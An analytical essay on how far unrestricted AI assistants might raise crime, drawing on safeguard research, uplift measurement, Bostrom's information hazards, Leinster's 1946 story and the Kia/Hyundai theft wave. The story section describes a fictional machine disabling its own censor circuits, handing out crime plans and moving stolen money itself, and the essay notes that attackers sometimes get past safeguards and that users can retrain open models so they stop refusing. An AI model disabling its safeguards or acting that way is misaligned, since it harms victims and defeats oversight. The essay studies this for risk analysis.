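# Unrestricted AI assistants and crime: what happens when anyone can ask for dangerous knowledge

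## What lies between a dangerous answer and a crime

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Their makers train them to refuse some requests, such as for help with building a weapon or defrauding a pensioner. An unrestricted assistant would answer any question frankly, and nobody would monitor the people who asked. Murray Leinster imagined a home machine of this kind in a 1946 short story. If everyone had such an assistant, and its answers about crime were correct, how much more crime would there be?

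A dangerous answer leads to harm only if someone wants to use it and manages to, and people drop out at every stage. Any estimate of that harm depends on how many drop out, at which stages, and whether an assistant would help them continue.

Refusals are only one of a model's safeguards. Companies also filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor conversations, ban accounts and report some users to the police. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in its second update that developers combine safeguards because each one sometimes fails. In tests, skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A company can also reserve its frankest answers for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, which is called vetted access.

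All of this assumes a closed model, one that people can reach only through its maker's service. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run privately and alter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer cannot recall these files once they are released. By default, the developer also cannot see what people do with them, and users can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests.

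Some AI systems are agents that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, so they can do work that an answer leaves to the reader.

### Harm from true information

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a burglar is more likely to succeed if he knows where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. If an assistant gives a would-be poisoner wrong instructions, they may do other kinds of damage, but they fall outside Bostrom's definition because they are false.

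Bostrom distinguishes several forms of the hazard. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can be dangerous. So can a bare idea, if a capable person can work out the rest. In an attention hazard, the danger comes from pointing someone to a potent method that is already public. This last form is the most relevant to assistants, because people often defend frank answers by saying that everything is on the internet anyway. Someone who wants to do harm has to find the good methods among a huge number of possible ones. A search engine leaves most of that sorting to the user, while an assistant will do it on request. Public facts can therefore become more dangerous when an assistant ranks and explains them.

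Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A curious user might similarly infer from a refusal that a question was worth asking.

Written instructions also do a poor job of conveying tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing or watching, such as judging by touch when dough is ready. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes that much of the practical know-how behind a biological weapon was never available through Google. He worries that a model could make up for this by guiding an average person through the work over weeks or months, finding faults as they appear, much as technical support does for a broken computer. If he is right, the need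 for tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier to someone with a model's help than to someone with only written instructions.

### The steps after the answer

A correct answer leads to harm only if the person who receives it has a motive and decides to act. They also need materials, the skill to use them, and an opportunity, meaning a target within reach when nobody interferes. Most offenders also want to escape afterwards, and the fear of getting caught weighs on their decision to try.

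In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which holds that a typical theft or assault happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The guardian can be a police officer or just a neighbour at a window. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of people inclined to it stays the same. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief*, gives the example of burglary, which becomes easier when most people work away from home and leave their houses empty during the day.

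Knowledge affects the three elements, though it is not one of them. Ekblom and Tilley (2000), in *Going equipped. Criminology, situational crime prevention and the resourceful offender*, argued that offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources for it. A safe, for example, is hardly a suitable target for someone until they learn how to open it. The Police Foundation's *Modes of prevention* accordingly lists limits on information and skills, along with limits on tools and targets, as ways to make crime harder.

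Sutton (2018), in *Routine Activity Theory's 'Mindless' Chemistry Meme masquerades as a theory of crime*, objects that the theory cannot explain failed attempts. If a passer-by stops the thief, a capable guardian was present, so researchers can confirm the theory's three elements only after a crime succeeds. The objection has some merit, and it is a good reason to count attempts and successes separately, since an assistant that led to a thousand failed robberies would be a different problem from one that led to ten successful ones.

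### A formula, with invented numbers

A simple product keeps the two apart:

*expected harm = people willing × share who try × chance of success × harm per success*

"Expected" means the average over many years. Researchers use similar formulas. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then adds up the results for different kinds of attack. It then subtracts the same sum for a world without AI. The difference is the marginal risk, the harm a system adds beyond what was already possible without it.

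The following table compares a rare crime that needs great skill and does enormous damage with a common one that needs little skill and does little damage each time. Every number in it is invented.

| | Rare crime, no assistant | Rare crime, with assistant | Common crime, no assistant | Common crime, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People willing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
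| Share who try in a year | 1% | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| Chance of success | 1% | 5% | 80% | 84% |
| Successes per year | 0.1 | 1.5 | 80,000 | 100,800 |
| Harm per success (dollars) | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm per year (dollars) | 100 million | 1.5 billion | 80 million | 100.8 million |

For the rare crime, attempts triple and the chance of success grows fivefold, so expected harm grows fifteenfold. The common crime already succeeds four times out of five, so even perfect advice could add no more than a quarter to the harm if the same people tried as before. Of the extra 20.8 million dollars in harm, additional attempts alone would produce 16 million and the better success rate alone 4 million. The remaining 0.8 million comes from the two combined. For easy crimes, then, the added harm depends mostly on whether the assistant brings in new offenders.

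Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain in which every required step has to work, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a crime has six steps and a person without training in the task has an even chance at each. All six go right about once in 64 tries. An assistant that makes one step certain improves this to one in 32, and one that raises every step to 80 per cent improves it to about one in four. If the person cannot get one necessary material, the chance stays at zero however good the advice on the other five steps. A single alarming answer is therefore weak evidence of danger, and help that continues through a whole project deserves more concern.

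Uplift is the usual word for this kind of improvement, meaning how much more a person can do with the assistant than with the next best source, such as a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. In the rare crime above, the ratio for success is 5. If a person could do nothing without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a reason for the closest scrutiny. But a rise from zero to one in a million would also make the ratio infinite, so an infinite ratio can reflect a tiny increase.

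Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, so two reports of it may not be comparable. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves the term for harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the gains of one model version over another.

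### More attempts, or better ones

Researchers can partly measure the chance of success in a laboratory. In a randomised trial, they randomly choose which participants can use an AI system and compare how well the two groups do. Vaccaro and colleagues insist that the group without AI should still have a search engine, because otherwise the trial compares the assistant with no help at all. Asking volunteers to commit the crime would be unethical, so trials use harmless tasks that resemble parts of it, and how closely they do so is open to dispute.

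A trial cannot show how many people would attempt a crime on their own, because its participants are recruited and told to try. That number depends on temptation and nerve, and the evidence for it has to come from crime figures before and after a method spread, court cases, and the records of AI companies. These sources are poor because abandoned plans leave little trace and a rise in recorded crime may have other causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminal groups use AI in cyberattacks, but could not establish whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

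Expert judgement does not fill the gap. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI of various abilities would change one type of attack. The estimates varied much more for quantities (attackers, attempts per attacker, damage) than for chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the quantities have no such limit, but it also means the experts disagreed most about the numbers that can change the total risk the most.

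*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models a hypothetical attack and assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This makes the risk easier to calculate, but it leaves out people who would not have considered the crime until an assistant described it as feasible. It also leaves out deterrence. A frank assistant asked how to rob a bank ought to mention how such robberies usually end, which might lead some people to drop the idea.

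How a model is released also matters. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model the public can use through its maker's service. The factor is lower if access is restricted and can be higher if the weights are open, because users can copy the model and remove its protections. The values are their own illustrative guesses.

### Ignorance, or everything else

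Amodei makes the clearest case that lack of knowledge prevents much of the worst crime. Mass killing requires motive and ability, and he thinks few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character and a career to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training. A powerful assistant would change this by giving the loner an expert's ability. Amodei applies the argument mainly to biology, and it covers only crimes that require rare expertise, not ordinary ones such as shoplifting.

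The opposite view is that lack of motive, lack of skill and fear of capture prevent most crime, so better answers would change little. According to an Open Oregon textbook, the criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued in 1990 that most ordinary crimes take little skill and that the people who commit them are impulsive and do not plan far ahead. In *Crime and Everyday Life*, Felson and Eckert warn against an "ingenuity fallacy", the belief that crime is generally clever, and write that most murders grow out of a stupid little quarrel. The United States had 17,250 murders in 2016. About 11,000 of the victims died of gunshots, and the records show 11 poisonings. It seems that hardly anyone kills in a way that requires expert advice. But poisoning may be rare because few people know how to do it and escape notice, and the count leaves out poisonings that nobody detects.

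Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that violent people may not want the weapons an assistant makes possible, and that few of them may have the patience for months of careful work. He considers this weak protection because, among millions of people over several years, one exception is enough. That reply is strong for a crime with millions of victims, but it has no force for burglary, where one exception adds only one burglary.

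Research on opportunity shows that small obstacles can stop a surprising amount of crime. Clarke describes how motorcycle thefts in Germany fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986, after the authorities began to enforce a helmet law. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse now stood out because they had no helmet. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000 over the same years and bicycle thefts fell, so few of the thieves can have switched to other vehicles. This suggests that an AI's refusal may matter even if it is a small obstacle. But the helmet law worked by raising the risk of getting caught, and every thief it deterred already knew how to ride a motorcycle. It therefore supports only by analogy the idea that a lack of knowledge prevents crime.

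Clarke's account of steering locks suggests that a barrier to crime works better when it leaves no easy alternative. In England, manufacturers fitted the locks only to new cars, and thieves turned to older ones. In Germany, every car had to have one, and theft fell and stayed down. When one assistant refuses a question that another answers, the situation looks more like England's.

If ignorance is the main obstacle to crime, crime should rise soon after a method becomes easy to learn, and some of the offenders should be newcomers. The rise should be steepest for crimes that used to require expertise. If other obstacles matter more, offenders will use AI mainly for crimes they would have committed anyway, and novices with excellent instructions will still get caught or fail to obtain the materials. A murderer's chat history alone cannot show which obstacles matter more, because it records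 what the killer asked but not what the killer would have done without an answer.

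## The machine that answers everything: Leinster's 1946 story

*A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) describes a country where every home has a "logic", a screen with a keyboard that serves as telephone, television, bookkeeper and library. People type a question and read the answer on the screen. Every logic draws on "the tank", a large building that holds all known facts and every recorded broadcast and shares them with other tanks across the country. The narrator is a logic repairman. The story appeared in a science-fiction magazine in March 1946 under the author's real name, Will F. Jenkins.

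As a safeguard, the system has "censor circuits" that are supposed to block forbidden questions and show a notice that public policy forbids the service. These stop children from asking about things they are too young to know, and the narrator hints that the circuits have other purposes too.

A factory fault too small for any gauge to detect then turns one logic into an individual, which the narrator later names Joe. One Sunday the family that owns it goes for a drive and leaves it switched on. That afternoon Joe rearranges the connections in the tank, disables all the censor circuits, and announces on everyone else's screen that anyone who wants to do something but doesn't know how should "ask your logic".

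### Murder, money and leftover soup

One of the narrator's colleagues makes the first dangerous request as a joke. He asks how to get rid of his wife, expecting the censor notice. The logic asks whether she is blonde or brunette, then tells him how to hide a household product in her dinner. The product contains an invented poison that kills only blonde women. The logic adds that no court could convict him, the police would probably never suspect him, and no human experiment had ever revealed the poison's effect.

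A fourteen-year-old whose father won't give him any money asks his logic how to make a lot of it fast. It gives him the simplest and most efficient counterfeiting device yet known, and he spends two thousand credits before the police catch him three days later. They have trouble telling his notes from real ones, and manage it only because he tinkered with a printer that already worked. A bank president asks for fun how to rob his own bank, gets a short and excellent plan, and shouts for the police. Over the next twenty-four hours there are fifty-four more robberies than usual, all expertly planned, and the police never work out how the thieves carried out some of them.

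The service stops when the father of the family switches Joe off at seven that evening, but his children switch it on again the next morning. By then the news has described Sunday's events, which makes more people want to try it. Somebody asks how to dispose of a torso in his cellar. A boy who wants to find buried treasure builds a machine that nobody understands afterwards, and the authorities catch him carrying home a bank's gold reserve. Other people ask how to get a large bank balance quickly, and the system acts as an agent and carries out the theft itself, using circuits in the tank to move money into their accounts.

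The narrator thinks the political requests put civilisation at risk. A man with a social conscience asks how to bring about his preferred form of society at once, without asking whether it would work, and gets an answer. A group that wants everyone to live in the woods nearly obtains a method for making people abandon the cities. A retired preacher learns how to cure the human race of lust with a special transmitter, and fails only because he needs money to build it and didn't think to ask how to raise it. Meanwhile, a "Superior Man gang" is quietly asking which weapons would let its members take over.

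Some of the answers are good. One person learns an attractive way to serve leftover soup. A drunk who wants to hide his drinking from his wife gets a remedy that sobers him up within five minutes, and he makes a fortune from the patent. Researchers at an electrical company have spent thirty years trying to get vacuum tubes to emit electrons without heat when one of them asks his logic, which tells him how.

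Joe makes two changes at once. It turns a reference library into an adviser that can solve new problems, and it disables the blocks on forbidden questions. Benefits such as the cure for drunkenness and the electron research presumably need only the first change. The tank's technicians try to restore the blocks one topic at a time. They have cut off the data on high explosives and are working on murder, but requests about counterfeiting are increasing by the minute.

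A single search also ends privacy. Laurine, an old girlfriend of the narrator who has had four husbands and shot one of them, asks how to find the narrator. His logic is unlisted, so Joe starts asking all users for their names, and anyone who types in a name sees everything the tank holds about that person. The narrator's wife sees her age, her debts, her husband's pay and his three arrests on the screen. She rings him, furious, and demands that he stop it. She also tells him that the woman next door has been lying about her age, then hurries off to look up a neighbour across the street before the service ends.

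When the narrator tells a technician to shut down the tank, the man laughs at him. The tank has done the computing for every business for years, distributes 94 per cent of broadcast programmes and carries all personal calls. The technician says that "Logics *are* civilization" and that people have forgotten how to run any other kind.

### A machine that means no harm

The narrator says Joe isn't vicious and doesn't want to replace humanity, only to work properly. It hands out perfect crimes, recipes and new industries with what he calls "a fine impartiality". He reflects that working out how to poison someone's wife differs only in degree from working out a cube root. Inspecting Joe for hostility would not have revealed the danger, which comes from its users combined with a standard of good service that ignores what they want the answers for.

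The same frankness allows the narrator to stop Joe. He guesses that only a logic could have set all this up, finds a coin-operated one in a restaurant, and asks where he can find the machine responsible. Logics can't lie, so the screen gives him the family's address. He swaps Joe for an ordinary logic, tells his employer that Joe got smashed, and hides Joe in his cellar.

He can't bring himself to destroy Joe, though. The machine could make him a couple of million dollars, and one day he might connect it briefly to ask how an old man can stop being old. He says the answer "couldn't be allowed out general, of course", because the young need room. He believes he saved civilisation by switching Joe off, but he is now considering a form of vetted access in which he is the only approved user.

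### What the story takes for granted

Isaac Asimov introduced the story in a 1982 anthology and called it prophetic. If one reads "home computers" for "logics", he thought, Leinster gets things right. The Computer History Museum doubts that many such authors meant to predict anything, and suggests that they were telling stories about universal themes such as dependence on tools and the fear of losing control of them. That fits the scene with the technician very well. But a writer can be right about the machines and wrong about the crime wave, which depends on several further assumptions:

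- The answers are never wrong. The narrator believes in the poison immediately, because a logic can no more make a mistake than any other computing machine.
- Following them takes no skill. The drunk carries out his instructions when he can hardly walk, and a schoolboy's counterfeiting device works.
- The materials are cheap and close at hand, such as shampoo or shoe polish. Leinster relaxes this one now and then: the preacher needs funds, and a method for transmuting metals uses so much power that it pays only for radium.
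- The answers include discoveries new to science. A library or search engine could not have supplied them, and the police have never seen the methods before.
- Nobody traces who asked. The tank records every business conversation, yet no detective thinks of searching it for people who wanted to know about robbing banks.

The first three assumptions make success almost certain. The last makes people less afraid of getting caught, so more of them should try. New discoveries have both effects, because defenders can't prepare for a method nobody knew about the day before. With nearly all the practical obstacles gone, the amount of crime depends mainly on how many people want to commit it.

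Even so, Leinster's crime wave is smaller than one might expect. He doesn't say how large an area the fifty-four extra robberies cover, or how many robberies are normal there. The colleague who gets the murder plan does nothing with it, the narrator telephones a warning to the tank, and the bank president calls for the police. A story isn't evidence of how real people would behave, but Leinster evidently didn't think most people would commit crimes just because they had learned how.

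Leinster also gives criminals an advantage by having nobody ask a logic how to protect a bank or detect forged notes, and he never explains why. The narrator is the first person to use one for defence, and his method works within minutes. Joe also advertises its service on every screen, so some people get the idea of asking from the machine. An assistant that only waited for questions might cause less trouble.

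### A ban without a reason

Switching Joe off ends the supply of new answers because there is only one Joe, though the police keep finding improved burglars' tools for a couple of years afterwards. In 1956 the same magazine, *Astounding Science Fiction*, printed Asimov's *The Dead Past*, a story about a dangerous capability that can't be switched off.

The capability is chronoscopy, a way of viewing past events on a screen. A government department controls its use. Scientists may work only in fields for which they hold a grant, and the authorities make sure that research in chronoscopy has stopped. Arnold Potterley, a mild historian who wants to see ancient Carthage, has spent two years asking for permission. He persuades a young physicist, Jonas Foster, to do the forbidden research.

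Foster discovers a much simpler design, which anyone could build at home from a few commonly sold parts. He also finds that no chronoscope can show anything from more than about 125 years ago, so the department's bulletins on ancient history are a hoax. He concludes that officials are suppressing science and decides to publish, whatever the consequences for him. By then Potterley has changed his mind. His wife wants to spend her days watching their daughter, who died in a fire at age three, and he is afraid of what she will learn about how the fire started. He reports Foster to Thaddeus Araman, the head of the department.

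Araman threatens Foster with prison without trial, and explains why only when Foster still refuses to keep quiet. The past begins an instant ago, so a chronoscope focused on a hundredth of a second ago shows the present. Anyone who owned one could watch a neighbour, a spouse or a business rival at any moment, even in the dark. Foster gives in at once, but his uncle, a science writer, has already sent the design to half a dozen publicity outlets. The uncle hoped to take the blame and save his nephew's career, and to make some money for both of them. He expects five hundred people to know how to build a chronoscope within a week.

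Araman complains bitterly that the three men assumed the government was stupid and tyrannical. They had reason to, since it had published false history and was ready to jail a man without a trial. Foster's quick surrender suggests that an honest explanation at the start would have stopped him. But explaining why the chronoscope is forbidden would also reveal that it is a perfect spying device. Officials can keep the reason secret and lose the cooperation of people like Foster, or give it and spread the idea. A model that refuses to help with a poisoning is usually in an easier position, since everyone already knows the reason.

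The ban held for fifty years, then failed because Foster's design came out of research on artificial gravity, which nobody in the department had thought to control. Surveillance failed as well. Araman's staff used their own chronoscope on Potterley and Foster, but it shows events only at the speed they happened. The staff spent a full day looking for the important moments of the previous six months and had no time left to check the uncle. Classics of Science Fiction's *The Dead Past by Isaac Asimov* (2023) quotes a version in which Araman's last speech ends "Arrest rescinded", words that the magazine text lacks. They fit the situation, because there is little point in holding the men who leaked the design once it is in circulation.

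### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way, had been enough to make one.

Szilard would have faced Araman's dilemma. If he asked colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, few would agree, and if he told them, he would spread the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. The government could also confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Scientists in other countries would make the same discovery independently. Bostrom concludes that censorship is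 at best a stopgap.

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no one can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and governing states. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

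For weapons that individuals could make, the argument depends on a small group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would act to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, and the threat of punishment would not stop them.

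A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. In Leinster's story, the Superior Man gang could likewise do far more damage than Joe's bank robbers.

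Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recounts a real episode that resembles the thought experiment. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. The hint was enough for an expert, which fits Bostrom's account of dangerous ideas. But the bomb still needed plutonium, which governments control and nobody knows an easy way to make. Nielsen also observes that people seldom discover new weapons by chance and instead find them when better understanding directs the search.

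Bostrom argues that if anyone could build a bomb from household materials, the remaining defence would be to catch people while they prepare. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI systems interpret the recordings as they come in and pass anything suspicious to human officers. This avoids the weakness of Araman's chronoscope, which needed a person to watch each life in real time. The scheme would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than one per cent of world output. States would need to build it in advance, because they might have only hours or days to react once a new method is published.

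The main objection is that a tyrant could use the same system. Bostrom raises it himself and calls the danger "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that such an apparatus would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against worldwide surveillance for this reason and also raises the risk of a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. Bostrom replies that the designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one in a crisis. He doesn't claim that these replies settle the matter, and he gives no overall verdict. The objection has a clear advantage over the hypothesis because despotic governments already exist, while nobody has yet discovered a "black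 ball" technology.

Surveillance might also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises its victims and so increases the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion years after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real extremists. The effect might also be small. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows how many such people a catastrophe would require, and by the same reasoning doubling it would add a similar amount. Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Such a map would itself be an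 information hazard, because it would be very useful to the people it was supposed to stop.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that many people in the technology industry believe individuals and small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs or hacking. He had yet to see data showing such a trend for any of these harms. He also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb about equally lethal per dollar and saw no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. Both wrote four years before ChatGPT came out, so we can't infer from the absence of a trend up to 2018 what happens once anyone can ask an assistant for help.

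## Car thefts after a how-to video: Kia and Hyundai

Leinster's perfect robberies and Bostrom's household bomb are imaginary, but the United States has had a modest real case, not involving AI, of criminal know-how reaching the general public. From about 2021, videos on social media showed how to steal Kia and Hyundai cars that lacked an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting unless the right key is present. In the 2015 model year, immobilisers were standard on only 26 per cent of Kia and Hyundai models, compared with 96 per cent of other manufacturers' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025).

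The affected cars go back to the 2011 model year, yet until 2020 insurers received about as many theft claims for Kias and Hyundais as for other makes. Hardly any thieves seem to have noticed the weakness in those nine years, even though millions of the cars were on the road.

### The size of the rise

The institute pools insurers' records and counts theft claims per 1,000 cars insured for a year. The rate for Kias and Hyundais began to climb in mid-2020. Among those most at risk, it peaked at more than 37 in mid-2023. The average for all makes of the same model years, including Kias and Hyundais, stayed below three from 2019 to 2024.

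Police figures from individual cities also show a steep rise. In Philadelphia, reported Kia thefts rose by nearly 800 per cent between 2019 and 2022, and Hyundai thefts by nearly 400 per cent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kia and Hyundai thefts in Philly outpace other car manufacturers* (2023). Thefts of all cars more than doubled over the same period, and thefts of most common makes rose by a similar amount. Kia thefts in 2022 were therefore up to four and a half times what the general trend would predict, and Hyundai thefts up to two and a half times. New York police counted 966 thefts of the two makes in the first four months of 2023, nearly seven times as many as in the same months of 2022, according to Fortune (2023).

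Most of the additional vehicle thefts in Los Angeles between 2019 and 2021 involved makes other than Kia and Hyundai. Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft*, found that Kias and Hyundais rose from about 3 per cent of stolen vehicles in 2015–2019 to about 17 per cent in 2021–2022. Thefts of all vehicles rose from about 48 a day in August 2019 to 76 a day in October 2021. At those shares, Kias and Hyundais account for roughly 12 of the 28 additional thefts a day.

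By February 2023 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, had linked at least 14 crashes and eight deaths to the thefts, according to its *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft*. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues; SRS Keeps NHTSA Apprised* calls that an undercount, because the press had already reported 42 crashes. The consultancy found no organisation keeping an official total.

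### The thieves

Many of the people police caught were very young. In Milwaukee, where teenagers calling themselves the "Kia Boys" made the thefts famous, more than half of the car thieves caught were children, according to *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025). In Hamden, Connecticut, police arrested a 12-year-old and a 13-year-old who had crashed two stolen cars.

If ignorance had been holding people back, we would expect newcomers like these once the method spread. But arrest figures probably exaggerate their share, because an inexperienced driver who crashes or posts a video of the theft is easier to catch than a professional. Vice reported that most of the thieves got away. Criminologists quoted by Fortune (2023) also cautioned against attributing too much of the rise to teenagers.

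Beginners can do more damage per theft than professionals. A professional wants to sell the car, so he has reason to keep it intact, while a child who has never driven may kill someone with it. *A Critical Roadmap* attributes the deaths largely to this inexperience. Know-how can therefore increase the harm from each successful crime as well as the number of attempts, because it changes who commits the crime.

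### How much the videos caused

Car theft was rising anyway. *Changes in Crime Rates During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that in 29 US cities it jumped in the summer of 2020 and ended the year about a fifth above its usual level. But the pandemic and its aftermath affected owners of every make, and theft claims did not rise equally. According to Fortune (2023), Kias and Hyundais from model years 2015–2019 without immobilisers had 2.18 theft claims per 1,000 insured years in 2021, against 1.21 for all other manufacturers' cars of those years. The gap later grew much wider. The most likely explanation is that thieves had learned about the weakness. A general rise in crime cannot explain the gap, and neither can the missing immobiliser alone, which had made little difference for nine years.

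The thieves could have learned the method from friends as well as from videos. In December 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute reported that theft claims for Kias and Hyundais were over 30 times higher than in 2019 in Wisconsin, Milwaukee's state, and over 10 times higher in Colorado. The most notorious video appeared on TikTok only on 12 July 2022 and stayed up for two weeks. Other videos came earlier, but sources disagree about when they began to spread. Vice says 2021, while USAFacts says they went viral in June 2022. There is therefore no clear starting date for comparing thefts before and after the videos.

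In *Why Didn't Auto Theft Surge Everywhere All At Once?*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) compared car theft across cities before and after the July video. In New Orleans, thefts of Kias and Hyundais began to rise the day it appeared. Philadelphia and Chicago had immediate jumps too. But a dozen other cities had no surge until much later, and in Baltimore car theft tripled almost overnight a year after the video. Asher had written in 2023 that the video contributed to an enormous spike in thefts. He still thinks it contributed in the cities with immediate jumps, but he calls the pattern elsewhere a mystery.

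Portland, Oregon, is perhaps the best evidence that thieves hadn't known how to steal Kias and Hyundais. Car theft surged there in 2021, but the two makes accounted for less than 3 per cent of the stolen cars. From July 2022 their share climbed until it nearly matched the share Denver had seen before the video. Portland evidently had plenty of car thieves who were ignoring the easiest cars to steal. However, the change in share doesn't show whether those thieves switched targets or beginners joined them.

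In Los Angeles, however, researchers led by P. Jeffrey Brantingham of the University of California, Los Angeles, concluded that the method had spread mainly by word of mouth and that social media's influence in the city was probably small. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) describes their study. Thefts of the Hyundai Sonata began to climb steeply in the city in February 2021. The researchers tested whether thefts there helped to predict national Google searches for "Kia Boys", or the reverse, and found that the thefts came first.

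That test is weaker than it sounds, because searches for a nickname measure how famous the trend was, and a teenager can watch a tutorial in a feed without searching for it. The studies' counts also differ widely, though both used police records. Walford gives a pre-pandemic average of about 37 stolen Sonatas a week, whereas the shares found by Jobanputra and colleagues imply only about six stolen Hyundais of all models a week. Jobanputra and colleagues warn that the files mix thefts with recovered cars and traffic reports, which may explain the difference. Both studies found that the rise in Los Angeles began well before the summer of 2022.

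Know-how probably caused most of the rise in thefts specific to these cars, but the videos were only one way it spread. They seem to have set off sudden jumps in some cities and made little difference where thieves already knew the method. The long delays elsewhere suggest that people also needed something local, perhaps a friend who had done it, before they acted on what was already online.

The videos may also have given thieves a motive. Fortune describes the thefts as "performance crime", meaning crime committed partly for an audience. Someone who learned the method in a private conversation with an assistant would get the instructions but no audience. A social media feed also shows its tutorials to bored teenagers who never asked for them, much as Joe advertised on every screen.

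### Removing the videos and repairing the cars

TikTok and other platforms worked with Hyundai to remove such videos, but new ones kept appearing and more waves of thefts followed, according to Fortune. Vice found the trend thriving on Instagram. In July 2025, police in Des Moines, Iowa, were still blaming online tutorials for thefts by teenagers, according to WHO Radio's *An Online Trend Sparks an Increase in Car Thefts in Des Moines* (2025). The removals may have kept some people from seeing the method, but there is no way to count any thefts they prevented.

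The manufacturers also changed the cars. In February 2023 they began offering a free software update to owners of about 3.8 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias. Once a driver locks an updated car with the remote, it will start only with a key in the ignition. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared updated cars with eligible cars without the update, allowing for differences such as model, state and the driver's age. Updated cars had 46 per cent fewer theft claims and 52 per cent fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle.

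Vandalism claims, however, were 50 per cent higher for the updated cars. The institute suspects that thieves were breaking in but failing to drive away. If so, the update reduced successful thefts more than attempts, and some owners had their cars damaged instead of stolen.

By December 2024, theft claims had fallen from their peak by 71 per cent for eligible Hyundais and 68 per cent for eligible Kias. The update's direct effect can't account for all of that. Hyundai said 68 per cent of its vulnerable cars had received the update, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia's Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025). If the update cut claims on those cars by 46 per cent, total claims would have fallen by only about 31 per cent. In insurers' data, the share of updated Hyundais was 41 per cent, so the fall would have been about 19 per cent.

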